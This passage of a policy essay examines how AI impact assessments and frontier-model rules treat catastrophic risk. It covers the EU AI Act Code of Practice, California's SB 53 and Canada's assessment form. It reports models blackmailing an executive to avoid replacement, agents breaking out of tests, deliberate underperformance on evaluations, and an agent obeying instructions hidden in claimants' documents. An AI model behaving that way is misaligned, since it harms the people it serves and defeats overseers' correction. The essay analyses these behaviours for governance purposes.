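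The Supreme Court narrowed the assessments further in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (May 2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah after preparing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. Opponents said the board should also have examined the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway's supporters. The majority held that courts must give agencies wide latitude, and that the board did not have to assess separate projects that it neither built nor regulated, even if it could foresee them.

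Seven County shows that a harm can be entirely foreseeable and still fall outside an assessment, though the case did not concern a rare disaster. The railway was meant to increase drilling, yet its assessment did not have to cover the effects of that drilling. The benefits agency's assessment leaves out misuse of the same model elsewhere for much the same reason, and redefining "foreseeable" would not change that.

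### Three AI risks under the 1986 test

The 1986 rule never applied to AI companies, and no AI law copies it. It is still useful for judging whether a risk is too speculative to assess, because it distinguishes improbable harms from harms that lack evidence. The evidence has to support every step from the model to the catastrophe, so the step with the least evidence matters most.

| Risk | Best published evidence | Weakest step | Likely result |
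|---|---|---|---|
| Model-assisted cyberattack | Real intrusions in which models did much of the work | From costly damage to mass deaths | Passes for damage in the billions |
| Model-assisted biological attack | Models' performance on expert laboratory questions, past attempts by terrorists | Whether a model helps with practical work | Passes, if the assessor states the gaps |
| Loss of control | Agents that broke out of tests, deceptive behaviour in experiments | From a rule-breaking agent to a catastrophe | Passes for limited incidents, doubtful for global ones |

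In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. The model carried out most of the operation. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which didn't use AI, caused damage that the US government put at more than $10 billion. A largely AI-run attack and an attack on that scale have therefore both happened, but not together. Predicting an AI-run attack that causes that much damage takes some inference, but it isn't pure conjecture, and Murray and colleagues have published a method for making that inference. There is less evidence for an attack that kills thousands of people, so an assessor would have to explain which hospitals, water systems or power lines could fail and for how long.

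SB 53 would leave out many of these attacks for a different reason. Its cyberattack clause covers only a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs at each stage falls outside it, even if the attack was foreseeable.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its releases of biological agents in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It later used nerve gas on the city's subway, in 1995. Its history is evidence that some people want to kill with biological agents, and that technical difficulty has stopped at least one such group. It is uncertain whether an AI model would remove that difficulty. Models have matched top virologists at answering questions about laboratory problems, but a randomised trial of novices found no detectable benefit from mid-2025 models.

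The conflicting results don't make the risk mere conjecture. Under the 1986 rule, an assessor would report both the trial and the test scores, state that nobody has run a comparable trial with 2026 models, and still analyse the attack. Companies often say they can't rule out that their model would help someone make a weapon. This describes the limits of their tests, so for evidence an assessor should rely on the scores behind the statement rather than the statement alone.

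**Loss of control.** In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies, acting as office assistants in a fictional firm, sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was real, and it is credible evidence that agents can exceed the limits set for them and damage other people's systems. A provider assessing its internal tests could no longer call such an incident speculative.

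The route from there to thousands of deaths is much less certain. The 1986 rule allowed theoretical approaches, but only ones generally accepted by scientists, and experts have not agreed on how to model this risk. An assessor could reasonably exclude a scenario in which a system takes over the world, while including one in which an agent disables part of a hospital network. More scenarios would count as reasonably foreseeable if researchers showed more of the steps leading to them. When a statute includes loss of control, as California's does, a developer can't dismiss the whole category, but the evidence for those steps is still missing.

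### A company's own findings

In law, a careful person is usually assumed to have the knowledge that the person being judged has or ought to have. Chemists, for example, have to foresee reactions that would surprise a shopkeeper. Similarly, a company that trains an advanced model should foresee more than a deployer would.

Publishing a finding about a risk makes it much easier to prove that the risk was foreseeable. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against biological and chemical weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. The company would struggle to argue later that it had never anticipated such misuse. The Diablo Canyon judges reasoned similarly about the NRC, which was preparing for an attack that it called too speculative to assess. One company's findings can also count against its competitors, because a careful firm releasing a similarly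 capable model a year later would read the earlier results and check whether they apply to its own model.

Voluntary guidance has a similar effect. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to identify foreseeable misuse, giving cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as examples. It also recommends tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. Although the guidance isn't binding, a court could consult it to learn what a careful developer does.

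If published findings create duties, companies have a reason to publish fewer findings or describe them vaguely. Compulsory disclosure reduces that incentive. SB 53 requires some disclosure, though developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

### Guesswork and wilful ignorance

The case for a foreseeability test rests partly on experience with the worst-case rule. A duty to assess every conceivable disaster would bury the plausible ones among the absurd ones, and it would be difficult to enforce because no company could prove that it had finished. Companies can also challenge unclear duties in court, as in the Colorado lawsuit, although CFO Dive reports that xAI's complaint was about the vagueness of "algorithmic discrimination", not of "reasonably foreseeable". Judges have long experience with foreseeability, and they apply it to what a company could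 have known when it acted rather than in hindsight.

The most serious objection to the "reasonably foreseeable" standard is that it can reward a company for not looking for risks. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge costs $3 million, and that a bad result would oblige the developer to spend $40 million on safeguards. A developer that skips the tests may save $43 million, and it breaks no duty under a law that covers only known risks. If the law covers reasonably foreseeable risks, a regulator can argue that a careful developer would have tested. But the regulator needs evidence that the model had dangerous knowledge, and the best evidence would have come from the skipped tests.

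The 1986 rule partly solved this problem by requiring agencies to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. Under that rule, an assessment of the new model would have to include the $3 million tests or explain why they cost too much. Article 9 also requires tests before a high-risk system goes on sale, but these tests mainly check whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act. They would not show what else the underlying model can do.

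The other objection is that evidence takes time to gather and models change within months. The trial of novices, for instance, covered older models than those on sale when it was published. If assessors wait for credible evidence about each model, their judgment of what is foreseeable may always be based on an earlier generation. The 1986 test is less rigid than this, because a trend across several generations is itself evidence that assessors may use to judge the next one.

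Legislators can fall behind as well. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers every year, starting by January 2027. The definition of catastrophic risk is not on the department's list, so its three routes to disaster will stay the same unless the legislature changes them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a national law should also give agencies power to set standards and enforce them.

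Article 9 partly addresses the delay by requiring the provider to keep reviewing risks and to evaluate any new ones that appear in data from the system's use. This works well for recurring errors, such as repeatedly underrating one group's claims. The review comes too late if the first sign of a danger is the disaster itself, or if copies of the model can no longer be recalled.

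## What do rules for the most capable models assess?

The EU and several American states require companies that build the most capable AI models to assess the models themselves, whatever they are later used for. A provider has to consider that someone might use its chatbot to plan an outbreak, a risk that a benefits agency's assessment wouldn't cover. The EU duty began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, while deployers won't need a FRIA until December 2027.

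### Which models the EU covers

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, legislators used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, so the stricter duties for models with systemic risk start at a hundred times as much computing.

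A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it has, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. That argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

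The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the official text, lists the criteria. One is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The earlier example of 10,000 organisations sharing one flaw would meet that criterion, but the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.

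### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

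The article doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. Until a European standard exists, providers may follow a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led its drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

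A signatory first writes a general framework for managing risk. Before it sells a model, it identifies the model's risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reports to the AI Office.

**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
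- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A provider can't leave out these risks just because they have never happened. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but keeps only those that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code suggests giving weight to risks that would be hard to reverse, would arrive quickly or could be started by only a few people.

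In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act complained in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that a draft of the code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". The final text requires providers to consider fundamental rights, but a provider may look at discrimination, conclude that it isn't specific to the most advanced models, and assess it no further.

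For each risk it identifies, the provider then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The Code requires only that the number and detail of the scenarios be "appropriate".

To analyse a risk, the provider gathers outside information, tests the model, and works out how the model could lead to harm. A clean test record can mislead because attackers try harder than testers do, so testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

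Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment.

The provider decides what risk is acceptable by defining risk tiers in advance and specifying which safeguards each tier requires. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

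The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, the conditions that would invalidate those reasons, its test results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It updates the report when those reasons weaken, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The Code lists near misses as one ground for updating a report, including those involving a similar model from another company. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could therefore have required OpenAI's competitors to reconsider their own reports.

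The AI Office doesn't approve the model before its release. It receives the report by release day, or up to 15 working days later if the provider has acted in good faith and sent an interim version. If the provider publishes the model's weights on release day, an official who later finds a serious mistake in the report can't recall the downloaded copies.

### How the Code treats probability

Signatories must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, but they can express the estimate in words. A provider may use a score such as "moderate" or a risk matrix, so it can complete the step without giving a numerical probability, which is hard to produce for events with no record.

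The risk estimate also matters less to the decision than the model's capabilities do. Providers must define their tiers by capability, and may add risk estimates. For the four compulsory risks, they can't replace capability with another kind of criterion.

Suppose a provider sets a biological tier at a score of 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It then lowers the threshold to 40% as a safety margin, because the Code requires one and the provider's testers may not have seen the model's best performance. A model that scores 43% reaches the tier and needs the stronger safeguards, whether the provider estimates the yearly chance of an attack at one in 100 or one in 10,000.

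With this arrangement, a guess that a disaster is unlikely does not remove it from the assessment. Koessler and colleagues also favour basing decisions mainly on capabilities, but they would derive the capability threshold from a limit on risk. Under the Code, a provider must justify its tiers but does not have to state how much risk it considers acceptable. Two companies could both call their risk acceptable when one tolerates a hundred times as much as the other, and neither would have to disclose this in its report.

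Signatories have to forecast when a model will pass the highest tier they have reached, using a range of dates or a probability distribution. A regulator can check those forecasts within a year or two, unlike forecasts of catastrophe.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules in their first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine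 a company just for refusing a request for information.

It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers, and the test results in a Model Report are of limited use if nobody there has time to check them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

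### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, and must summarise the results of its assessments when it releases a model. It must usually report a critical incident to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

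The law sets a numerical threshold for the harm a catastrophe would cause, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, but it sets none for likelihood. The risk must be "material", and the developer chooses the capability thresholds used to identify such a risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. California's legislators included audits in an earlier version of SB 53 but removed them before passing it.

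### Models that companies use but don't sell

A deployer's assessment can't cover the months when a provider's staff use a model before anyone else can. The American and European rules both address this period in different ways.

In California, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months.

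The EU rules are less direct, because many of the duties depend on a company placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a provider's internal use of a systemic-risk model counts as placing it on the market. Under the Code, signatories assess risks throughout development, but may use quick automated tests at chosen points and save the full assessment until shortly before release. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research could run only the quick tests for a long time.

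### Two judgments from 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general instruction.

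On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing the model two days later, with the full cyber abilities available only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

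The "Critical" designation describes an ability, so it gives no probability that anyone will use Astra to cause a disaster. It also didn't stop the release. Whether the release was safe depends on how well the refusals and access limits work, which a reader can't judge from the designation.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A model might greatly help a skilled group make a known weapon without being able to design a new one. But a known pathogen can also kill thousands of people, so a model below this threshold could still pose a catastrophic risk.

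In both cases the company set the threshold and decided whether the model crossed it. Estimating the probability of the harm would still have required the company's judgment, but outsiders could have disputed the estimate.

### How the two kinds of assessment compare

The table sets the deployer's assessments in Canada and the EU beside the model rules in the EU and California.

| | Assessing a use | Assessing a model |
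|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An organisation decides to use a system for a covered purpose | Training passes a computing threshold, or the Commission designates the model |
| Assessor | The deployer | The provider, often with outside evaluators in the EU |
| Object | Effects on the people the organisation deals with | The model's dangerous abilities and how people could misuse it |
| Timing | Before first use, then after changes | During development, before release and afterwards |
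| Public access | Canada publishes the form, and a national authority receives the FRIA | The AI Office receives the full EU report, and the public may see a summary |
| Sanction | No specific EU fine for most deployers that skip a FRIA | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU, or $1 million a violation in California |

The model rules are much better suited to the engineered outbreak, because the provider has the model, can test it before release, and must consider biological attacks whether or not it thinks them likely. However, the people who might be harmed have less of a role than in a good FRIA. The Code lists interviewing the public or consulting communities only as one possible source of information.

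Different regulators also receive the results. The AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Union's 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of systems that run on their provider's own models, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure. A hospital or benefits agency that uses someone else's system still sends its FRIA to the national authority. Article 27 doesn't give the hospital, the agency or the national authority a right to see the model's full report, which the AI Office must treat as confidential.

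### What neither assessment covers well

A model can be dangerous without crossing a computing threshold. Hacker and colleagues point out that better training methods are weakening the link between computing and ability. They also worry about small models that are deeply built into critical infrastructure. The EU threshold would cover a huge model that hardly anybody uses but not one of these. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU threshold but below California's. California also exempts start-ups with little revenue from most duties, however capable their models are. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a particular model, but it must first notice the danger.

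Modified models are another problem, especially when anyone can download the weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. Removing the model's refusals might take only 10²¹, a ten-thousandth as much, so the person who removes them would have no duty to assess the result. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to test whether its safeguards still work after such tampering, but a provider that finds they don't can act only before it publishes the weights.

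Neither kind of assessment adds up failures across many deployments. Under the Code, a provider may treat its number of business users and its model's interactions with other AI systems as sources of risk, so it could in principle find a flaw that 10,000 customers share. Barrett and colleagues' voluntary guidance recommends that developers look for such correlated failures. But shared failure isn't one of the four compulsory risks, and a provider may not know which of its customers run hospitals. If several providers' models fail together because they were trained on similar data, each provider would see only its own part. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow to cover these cases because it is based on the abilities of single models.

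The rules for the most capable models also depend heavily on companies' own judgment. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight developers against the Code and listed frameworks for only five, with none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission.

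Hacker and colleagues report that some critics call the EU duties "risk theatre", because the duties could look strict while leaving the provider to decide which risks count. This objection has been weaker since August 2026, because the AI Office can now run its own tests and order changes. It still applies to the American laws, under which a state can punish a developer for breaking the developer's own framework but can't easily punish it for writing a weak one. Illinois's audits may help, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules could approve a model that stricter rules would have stopped.

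## How could impact assessments take in catastrophic risks?

A provider tests whether its model could help someone cause an outbreak, and a deployer assesses whom its system could harm, but neither learns much of what the other finds. Most of the possible reforms are meant to fix this. Some would change the questions or the scoring on the deployer's form. Others would let the deployer rely on an assessment by somebody with better access to the model, or have a government assess all its uses of one model together.

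### What existing frameworks ask about the worst harms

Parts of these reforms already exist in guidance and government rules. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023. Barrett and colleagues adapted it for developers of general-purpose models, in guidance often called the Berkeley profile. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, specifically covers impact assessment. US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and Australian agencies use a tool from their government's Digital Transformation Agency.

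| Framework | Status | What assessors do about very severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Stop work if "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary, mainly for developers | Identify whether a model "could lead to significant, severe, or catastrophic impacts" |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | Set thresholds for sensitive uses, and record failures and foreseeable misuse |
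| US memo | Compulsory for federal agencies | Assess every "high-impact" use, which includes uses that affect safety or critical infrastructure |
| Australian tool | Supports a compulsory assessment | Rate the risks that are specific to AI |

In the NIST passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, the advice to stop applies to significant impacts only when they are imminent and to severe harms only when they are already happening, while a catastrophic risk only has to be present. An organisation that followed this literally could not dismiss a catastrophic risk as unlikely. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could interpret "present" very differently.

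The Berkeley profile is more detailed and lists six sources of severe or catastrophic harm: bias that repeats across many uses, damage to public trust or democracy, failures that affect many systems at once, misuse such as weapons development, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Barrett and colleagues want developers to check for these before deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release.

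The US memo has the most useful trigger for a deployer. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including safety functions in dams and power grids and work with hazardous biological agents. An agency can rebut the presumption but can't ignore it just because an accident seems improbable. The FRIA, by contrast, exempts critical infrastructure.

Data & Society (2023) supported a similar list in an earlier draft of the US rules because it would let agencies guard against publicly known harms without a long assessment of each system. The draft list covered systems whose harms had already been demonstrated. A list limited to such systems would grow only after people were hurt, so it would also need entries for credible harms that have never happened.

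Australia updated its policy in December 2025 to require agencies to complete impact assessments. The Digital Transformation Agency says the assessment tool "does not replace a comprehensive risk management plan", so a catastrophic risk could belong in that plan instead. In a 2024 pilot version, officials rated risks by likelihood and consequence, an approach with the weaknesses of any risk matrix. They could stop after a short first part if every rating was low.

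### A short question that refers the case onward

One modest change would be to add a few screening questions at the start of the form. Officials would name the general-purpose model and version, say whether the system can act without a person approving each action, and say whether a failure or misuse could kill people, including non-clients. Certain answers would send the project to a specialist body, such as a national AI safety institute, instead of adding points to its score. This would make up for the deployer's lack of expertise, since a benefits official would only have to notice that a case needs an expert. The Canadian form is a small precedent, since officials already answer questions on it about the environmental effects of developing a system, whoever is affected.

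Referrals would mainly take up specialists' time. If 400 projects a year led to a referral and each took two days, the body would need about four full-time staff. If those projects used only ten models and the specialists spent 20 days on each model, one person could do the work. So it makes sense to organise referrals by model.

Officials could also answer "no" to the question about deaths because they had never imagined how deaths could happen. The questions about the model and its permissions are more reliable triggers, because they have factual answers.

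### Scores that a gap or a low guess cannot reduce

Another change would reverse the Canadian instruction to choose the lowest score when the answer is unknown. Scoring an unknown answer as the worst one would stop departments from lowering their scores by failing to investigate. The idea resembles the worst-case rule that American environmental agencies followed until 1986 and has a similar drawback. Many harmless projects would get high scores because a supplier was slow to reply. Officials would also have a reason to guess "no" rather than admit that they don't know.

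A department could first get a short period to question the supplier, and the high score would apply only if the supplier did not answer. This would give the supplier a commercial reason to respond. The current form already has an "unknown" option in its question about the proportion of clients a system will cover, and officials who choose it must explain why (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat).

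A severity override would go further. It would put a project in at least Level III if there were a credible way for it to cause, say, 100 deaths, whatever its other scores and however good its mitigation. A low likelihood could then not cancel the harm, and points for privacy or data could not dilute it. The NIST passage and the United Nations' principles on business and human rights both support this approach. However, people would dispute what counts as "credible", and some projects would need expensive safeguards against events that would never have happened.

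Neither change would be technically difficult, though an override would need a separate rule that runs after the points are added up. Kaye reports that the team in charge of the Canadian form calls it a work in progress.

### Findings that travel with the model

Deployers could answer any of these questions better if providers had to share what they know. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers include risk factors in their reports to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. Developers could leave security weaknesses out of the public version and still show them to auditors. EU deployers, by contrast, depend on what the system's provider passes on.

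A benefits office needs to know which safeguards depend on its own settings, how the model behaves with the permissions the office plans to give it, and whom to contact about a flaw. It also needs a warning when an update changes any of this. It does not need hundreds of pages about virology tests. The provider could write most of the necessary information once for all its customers, so the cost per customer would be low. A bigger worry is that an office might read "passed our safety tests" as a promise about its own system, which the provider has never seen.

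### One assessment of the model, many of its uses

In environmental law, "tiering" means basing narrower assessments on an earlier, broad one. An agency might assess the effects common to a whole programme of wind farms, and then examine only the effects on local birds and roads at each site. Under a 2023 amendment to the US National Environmental Policy Act, an agency can rely on the programme-wide review for five years without rechecking it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise.

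The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does something similar. It can certify a reactor design once, and a company that wants to build that design then cites the certificate and addresses what is particular to its site. When plants apply to renew their licences, the NRC also separates environmental issues it has settled for all plants from those each plant must examine.

For AI, a specialist body would assess a model's dangerous abilities, known failures and safeguards, perhaps starting from the provider's own tests. A deployer would cite that assessment and cover only its own use. The EU's rules already let a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA or a provider's assessment in similar cases. Tiering would give deployers information they lack and save work. Suppose a proper model assessment takes 2,000 hours, and a department's own, poorer attempt takes 100. If 40 departments each need only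 five hours to read the central assessment, the total falls from 4,000 hours to 2,200. The central assessment saves time once at least 22 departments use it.

The weakness of a shared assessment is that a mistake in it affects everyone who relies on it. In 2012 a US appeals court struck down the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general finding about used nuclear fuel. The commission then issued no final licences that depended on the finding for about two years, while it prepared a new one. With AI, the more likely problem is that a mistake goes unnoticed because each department assumes the central body has checked for mistakes.

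A model can also change far more within five years than a wind farm does. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide on scope, retraining is not a significant modification if the system's analytical capabilities and functioning stay largely the same. A department usually can't tell whether a supplier's update meets that description. An assessment for tiering would therefore need to name the model version, state the uses and permissions it assumes, and lapse when the specialist body finds that an update matters.

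### Counting who depends on one model

A government could also assess how much its services as a whole depend on each model. It could start with a register of which model each system uses, then plan for the failure of each one. This would address flaws shared by systems that use the same model, which no single deployer's form can show.

European financial regulators already do this for technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and insurers keep registers of their technology contracts and give them to supervisors. In November 2025 the supervisors used the registers to name 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they now oversee those suppliers directly.

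Acting on a government's register would cost more than keeping it. A government that found twelve payment services running on one model might have to keep a second supplier or trained staff in reserve. It would also have to protect the register, since an attacker could use it to choose which model to target.

### A benefits agency's agent on the Canadian form

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for public servants' pay cases. The department had a backlog and began with some cases that were more than a year old. The assistant reads a case, compares it with collective agreements and directives, and recommends what to do, "without ever taking action itself". The department reports that the assistant has cut handling time by 22% on average in one type of case. The assistant's raw impact score was 54 out of 126, or 43%. The project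 had 38 mitigation points, one more than it needed for a 15% deduction, which lowered the score to 46 and placed it at Level II.

A benefits agency could build a similar assistant on a commercial general-purpose model and make it an agent. The agent could open claims, write to claimants for missing documents, and change case records, including whether a payment is active. Officers would still decide every new claim. By comparison, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* organises the documents in a disability application and highlights key details for staff.

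The agent needs an assessment because the Government of Canada applies its directive to any system that supports an administrative decision about a client. The completed forms that show points for each answer used the previous version of the questionnaire, so this example uses the old points. Suppose the agency's answers match the pay assistant's, except that it calls the stakes of its decisions very high, which adds four points. Suppose also that it answers "no" to whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain, because the supplier hasn't told it and the instructions call for the lowest score.

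The raw impact score is then 58, or 46%. With the same mitigation, it falls to 49.3, or 39%, and the project stays at Level II. The agent's power to change records adds nothing to the score. On the old form, a connection to another IT system added four points whether the software could only read that system or could also change it. The current form has the same question. Its checklist of capabilities includes software that can "trigger specific actions", but officials do not have to say which actions, or how many records one error could affect.

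The table applies each change separately. The test result and the amounts of work are invented.

| Change | Result for the agent | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Screening questions | Referral, because the agent acts without approval for each step | Minutes for the agency, two days for specialists |
| Unknown answers score high | Raw score of 64 (51%), but 54.4 (43%) after the deduction | A letter to the supplier |
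| Severity override | At least Level III, whatever the score | A day to describe the worst credible failure |
| Provider's findings | The agency learns that the model obeyed hidden instructions in 1 of 200 tests | A few hours' reading |
| Tiering | The agency cites the model assessment and examines only the agent's access to records | Less work than assessing the model itself |
| Dependence review | The agency must keep staff who can process claims by hand | Minutes to register the model, then yearly staff costs |

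Scoring the two unknown answers as high adds six points, just enough to raise the raw score to Level III. The deduction for mitigation measures then returns the project to Level II, even though measures such as audit trails have nothing to do with the missing information. Scoring unknown answers as high would affect the result here only if a rule also prevented mitigation from offsetting them.

The override moves the project to Level III because the agency can describe a credible disaster. A faulty update could stop payments to 20,000 people during a cold week, and some could die without heating or medicine. But Level III adds little that would prevent this. The directive requires a human to make the final decision at that level, and officers already do. The agency would mainly need approval from a more senior official. An override would therefore work only if Level III also included safeguards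 against large failures.

The provider's findings would help more. If 400 claimants a year hid instructions to the agent in their documents, a failure rate of 1 in 200 would let about two succeed. The agency could limit the agent to the claim it is working on, so that each success altered one record instead of thousands. It could also cap the agent at 50 changes an hour. If an update went wrong at six in the evening and staff noticed at eight the next morning, the agent would have changed at most 700 records rather than 20,000.

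These changes add little to the agency's paperwork. The online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that produced these scores had about 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes to complete, though gathering the answers takes much longer. The specialist body and the provider would do most of the additional work.

None of this stops an outsider from using the same model to plan an outbreak. The central assessment would consider that danger, and a government that found it unacceptable could refuse to buy the model. But the attacker could still open an account unless a regulator had the power to restrict the model itself.

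### Leaving catastrophic risk to developers

Some would leave impact assessments as they are and make developers wholly responsible for catastrophic risk, because only the developer can test the model before release, retrain it or keep it off the market. A benefits official's opinion about pathogens adds no information, and an answer on the form might give ministers the false impression that somebody had checked the risk. Sharing responsibility would also let each party blame the other after a disaster. Finally, questions about catastrophe would take up officials' attention, so they might miss more of the ordinary errors that harm people.

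Much of this argument has support in the Berkeley profile, where Barrett and colleagues would give each task to the organisation with substantially more information or ability to act than others in the supply chain. Under that principle, developers would be responsible for all biological testing. The agency would be responsible for the agent's access to payment records, because the developer doesn't know which records the agent can change or who would go hungry if payments stopped.

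Chin observes that risk management is less mature downstream of the most advanced models than at the companies that build them. Chin also lists impact assessment among the measures for harms that affect outsiders, but not for weapons, whose harms the paper classes as staying with those involved. That classification is odd, because the victims of an outbreak would mostly be outsiders.

A defender of the developers-only approach could argue that departments should treat the stopped payments as an ordinary IT failure and handle them through security reviews and emergency planning. That is reasonable if the planners know what the software can do and which other services share its model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already requires departments to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change, so an assistant that gains the power to change records should get a new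 review. A government could add the model's name to that review and require suppliers to report serious flaws to every department listed as using the model. Benefits officials would not have to assess risks from pathogens.

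## Would catastrophic-risk questions dilute attention to present harms?

Some critics would rather leave catastrophic risk off impact assessments, even though a benefits official could answer a few factual questions about an AI model in minutes. They argue that attention to disasters that have never happened takes time, money and political interest away from people whom automated systems already harm.

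### The case for leaving catastrophe out

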